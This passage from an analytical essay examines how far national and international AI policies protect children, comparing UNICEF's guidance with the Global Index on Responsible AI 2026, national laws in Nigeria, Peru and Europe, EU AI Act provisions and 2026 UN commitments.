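The Leiden scholars, by contrast, wanted UNICEF's guidance to apply the precautionary principle because harm to children might become clear only much later. They pointed to a Council of Europe recommendation to ban automated profiling of children unless it is in the child's best interests or serves an overriding public interest. Under such a rule, whoever wants to profile children has to justify it, whereas UNICEF's call to halt harmful practices requires someone else to show the harm. The scholars also objected that UNICEF treated AI as inevitable when it should first have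 asked whether a problem needed technology at all.

UNICEF's later statements partly support the scholars. In June 2026, UNICEF said that "a generation is growing up inside a global experiment", and that evidence on cognitive development and emotional dependency was only beginning to emerge. But UNICEF also wants more children to have access to AI, and always waiting for proof would delay useful tools, such as those for children with disabilities. The case for precaution is much stronger for AI companions, which may foster emotional dependency and whose benefits to children are still uncertain.

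## Whether naming children in AI policy protects them

UNICEF wanted governments to say more about children in their AI policies. Whether this protects children depends on what a government writes and what it does afterwards.

A national strategy that says AI tutoring software will help pupils learn merely mentions children. A promise that the education ministry will publish privacy rules for the software by a certain date is a commitment. A law that forbids suppliers to sell pupils' data and sets a penalty is a binding rule. Evidence of implementation shows that somebody has acted on the text, for example that a regulator has inspected the suppliers or fined one of them.

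Even a policy that is implemented may not protect children, since an inspector might check the paperwork and miss a data leak. Governments don't always take these steps in order, and some run programmes for children without a written policy.

The 2020 review measured mentions of children, and its authors judged commitments by reading the policy texts. The best evidence on implementation now comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, in which the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa compares 135 countries and jurisdictions.

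### The Global Index on Responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) draws on 376 frameworks and 828 government initiatives. Researchers in each country looked for public evidence of what the national government was doing between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. They worked with documents in the national languages, whereas UNICEF's desk research covered only four languages. Other reviewers then checked their coding.

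In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) define a framework as a law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline that addresses AI in relation to a particular subject. They recorded frameworks on 17 subjects, including children's rights, AI literacy, gender equality and labour protection. They then looked for initiatives that put each framework into effect, such as a funded programme, an oversight body or a training course.

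They found AI literacy frameworks in 71 countries and children's rights frameworks in 55. Only 27 of those 55 countries, or one in five of all the countries studied, showed evidence of implementing their children's rights frameworks. These frameworks mostly dealt with the use of AI to exploit, manipulate or harm children, for instance through targeted advertising. This covers the protection part of UNICEF's scheme but little of participation.

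In Europe, 25 of 32 countries had a children's rights framework, compared with six of 39 in Africa and none of the eight in the Caribbean. Much of the European figure comes from EU law, which the researchers counted as a framework for each of the 21 EU states they say they assessed. Of the other 114 countries, 34 (about 30%) had a framework.

The bar for implementation was also low, since a single workshop on children's rights could put a country among the 27. Across all subjects, 70 countries had run training courses or workshops to implement a framework, but only 28 had an independent oversight body. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed work that governments didn't publicise, and for EU law they counted only national initiatives, not enforcement by the European Commission. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether these measures achieve their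 aims.

### Comparison with 2020 and with other groups

The gap between 71 and 55 seems to fit UNICEF's old complaint that governments treat children as pupils and future workers. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments are "moving faster to prepare children for AI than to protect them".

The two findings don't form a trend, however. UNICEF counted words in about 20 national AI strategies, while the index records whether any of several kinds of document exists. A country with one sentence on children in its strategy and a strict law on children's data would score low in UNICEF's count and high in the index. The index also covers many poorer countries that had no strategy for UNICEF to read in 2020. The index's first edition, from 2024, is a better baseline, and Adams and colleagues describe children's rights as one of the slowest-growing subjects since then.

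The index is more useful for testing whether governments neglect children in particular. The table gives the index's counts for several subjects. The initiatives counted include those in countries without a framework.

| Subject | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Reskilling and upskilling | 72 | 77 |
| AI literacy | 71 | 86 |
| Children's rights | 55 | 37 |
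| Gender equality | 55 | 41 |
| AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 49 | 47 |
| Labour protections | 39 | 30 |

Governments put skills before protection for adults too. The gap between reskilling and labour protection is 33 countries, about twice the gap between AI literacy and children's rights. Gender equality has the same number of frameworks as children's rights, but evidence of implementation in slightly fewer countries (24).

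Children's rights fall near the middle of the index, although Adams and colleagues call them one of its weakest subjects. The subject has 41% coverage, against an average of 42%, and ranks joint tenth out of 17. It does somewhat worse on implementation, with evidence for 49% of frameworks against 55% across all subjects.

These figures support the official who replies to UNICEF that governments have neglected everyone, but they don't test UNICEF's other argument, that the same neglect harms children more than adults.

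### Nigeria and protections outside AI strategies

Another objection is that an AI strategy is the wrong place to look for protections for children. Nigeria is a good test of this because its AI strategy and its data protection law serve different purposes. According to Adams and colleagues, the 2025 strategy calls for wider AI literacy and a skills programme that includes teacher training. A government scheme called 3 Million Technical Talent supports this with AI and machine learning courses designed to reach young people across the country.

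Nigeria's protections for children are in the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023, which requires the consent of a parent or guardian before anyone processes a child's personal data. The Act also prohibits subjecting people of any age to decisions based solely on automated processing. A 2025 directive adds stronger safeguards for children's data. A reviewer who read only the strategy would miss these protections, so the objection to reviewing strategies alone is right. A strategy that deals mainly with skills doesn't prove that a country leaves its children unprotected.

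But a data protection law covers only some of what UNICEF asked for. It doesn't give pupils a say in which software their school buys, or stop a chatbot from encouraging a lonely child to depend on it. The rule on automated decisions also has a gap. It covers only decisions that are solely automated, so it doesn't apply when a caseworker approves every risk score that a program produces.

The objection also doesn't work as a general defence of governments. The index's researchers looked well beyond strategies and still found no children's rights framework in 80 of the 135 countries. That number may be too high, because a general child protection law that doesn't address AI would probably not count. Even so, the researchers are unlikely to have overlooked rules like Nigeria's in most of the 80.

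The Gambia has a separate policy on protecting children and vulnerable groups online, which covers harms that AI makes worse and assigns duties to internet providers, mobile operators and law enforcement. Article 12 of Peru's binding 2025 decree on AI requires digital services that use AI to take account of the different needs of children, adolescents, women and girls. Putting a child-specific provision in a general AI rule is close to what UNICEF recommended, although the phrase "take account of" gives enforcers a lot of discretion.

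### What followed from UNICEF's guidance

UNICEF invited governments and businesses to try its draft guidance and report openly on what worked and what didn't. Eight organisations from Finland, Japan, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. Vosloo and Penagos name three of them: the fashion retailer H&M Group, the Nigerian start-up Imìsí 3D and the Finnish start-up SomeBuddy.

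The Alan Turing Institute ran one of the British pilots, in which it questioned public sector workers but did not use the guidance to build or alter an AI system. The pilot produced a case study for UNICEF. After mapping transnational frameworks, the institute's team went on to study national law for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The resulting *Mapping Study on the rights of the child and artificial intelligence* (Aitken, Mahomed and colleagues, 2024) recommends child rights impact assessments and meaningful engagement with children, much as UNICEF does.

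This influence is real but limited to research and advice. A pilot that surveys officials can't show that a council made a better decision about a child.

Scotland went further, at least on paper. Vosloo and Penagos reported in November 2021 that its government had formally adopted UNICEF's guidance as part of its national AI strategy. This is a commitment in terms of the four steps, but they name no rule, budget or public service that changed because of it. The Scottish government could apply the guidance in schools and social services, which it controls, but the UK parliament controls data protection law.

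Finland funded UNICEF's project and helped develop and test the guidance, but told the Council of Europe in 2023 that its own AI strategy did not mention children. DataEthics.eu had reported that UNICEF counted 657 words for Finland. Both statements could be right if those words were about skills and work in general, or if the two sources refer to different documents.

### Binding rules in Europe

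The Council of Europe's survey found little law specific to AI and children's rights just before the EU adopted its AI Act. The survey ran from July to October 2023, and 16 member states replied. Only Portugal reported a legal framework on the subject, a 2021 charter on human rights in the digital era, and that charter deals with AI and children in separate articles. Five states had no such law but pointed to guidance documents, and seven had neither.

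Most of the states without a framework told Aitken and colleagues that they had not yet considered the subject in enough depth. Many were also waiting for the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Germany and Switzerland said a major reason for not acting was that they believed existing law was sufficient. However, two states agreed that the EU's data protection regulation was enough to protect children's privacy in relation to AI, while four disagreed. Germany itself pointed out that the regulation does not require companies to verify a child's age.

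Comparing Portugal's lone answer in 2023 with the 25 European countries in the 2026 index exaggerates the advance, because part of the difference comes from what counts as a children's rights framework. The index counts the EU's data protection regulation as one, but that regulation already applied in 2023, when EU governments said they had no such framework.

The AI Act of 2024 added new binding rules. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. This ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It protects elderly people as well as children. Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

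Article 9 places a more specific duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must consider whether their product is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. These systems include software used to decide school admissions, grade pupils or detect cheating in exams. A general chatbot usually falls outside this category, so its provider has no duty under Article 9 to consider children, even if millions of them use it. The provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

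The high-risk duties also have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A school that buys grading software today therefore can't rely on them.

The same amendment added a ban on nudification apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Only the part on child sexual abuse material is specific to children, since the part on nudification also protects adults. Adams and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which in 2025 assessed 8,029 AI-generated images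 and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse.

Of the measures discussed here, this ban is the clearest example of a binding rule against a known harm to children. But it applies only in the EU, and the AI Act regulates those who supply AI systems or use them professionally. If a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home, any penalty for the pupil has to come from other law. By 5 December 2026 the ban had applied for less than a week, too short a time to judge enforcement.

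### International commitments in 2026

International organisations have been making commitments rather than binding rules. On 19 January 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, joined a dozen UN bodies and other organisations in signing the UN joint statement on AI and children's rights (IPU, 2026). According to ITU, more than 50 organisations are co-branding partners of the statement.

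The text, dated November 2025, is more concrete than most of the principles UNICEF criticised in 2020. It urges states to give specific government bodies clear authority over children's rights in AI and enough money for the work. It also calls on states to publish child rights impact assessments in language that children understand, guarantee effective remedies, and criminalise child sexual abuse material made with AI. If states did all this, they would fill many of the gaps in implementation that the index revealed. But the statement, signed by international bodies and UN experts, does not bind any government. National parliaments could turn the recommendations into laws and budgets, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union can't make them do it.

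Seventeen governments had joined the coalition when it launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to UN News. They included Brazil, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and Morocco. Nine of the 17 are EU members and so are already bound by the AI Act. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, were not on the list.

The coalition's members promised to share evidence and to bring children's views into the design, introduction and oversight of AI systems. They describe including children's views as a legal obligation under children's right to be heard. States do have this obligation, but it comes from the 1989 Convention, and the coalition adds no penalty for ignoring it. The day before the launch, the UN Secretary-General had called for another commitment, an AI Child Safety Pledge.

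Daily Sabah reported that UNICEF's executive director, Catherine Russell, was still asking for stronger government oversight of AI at a Reuters conference in New York on 1 December 2026. The EU's ban took effect the next day.
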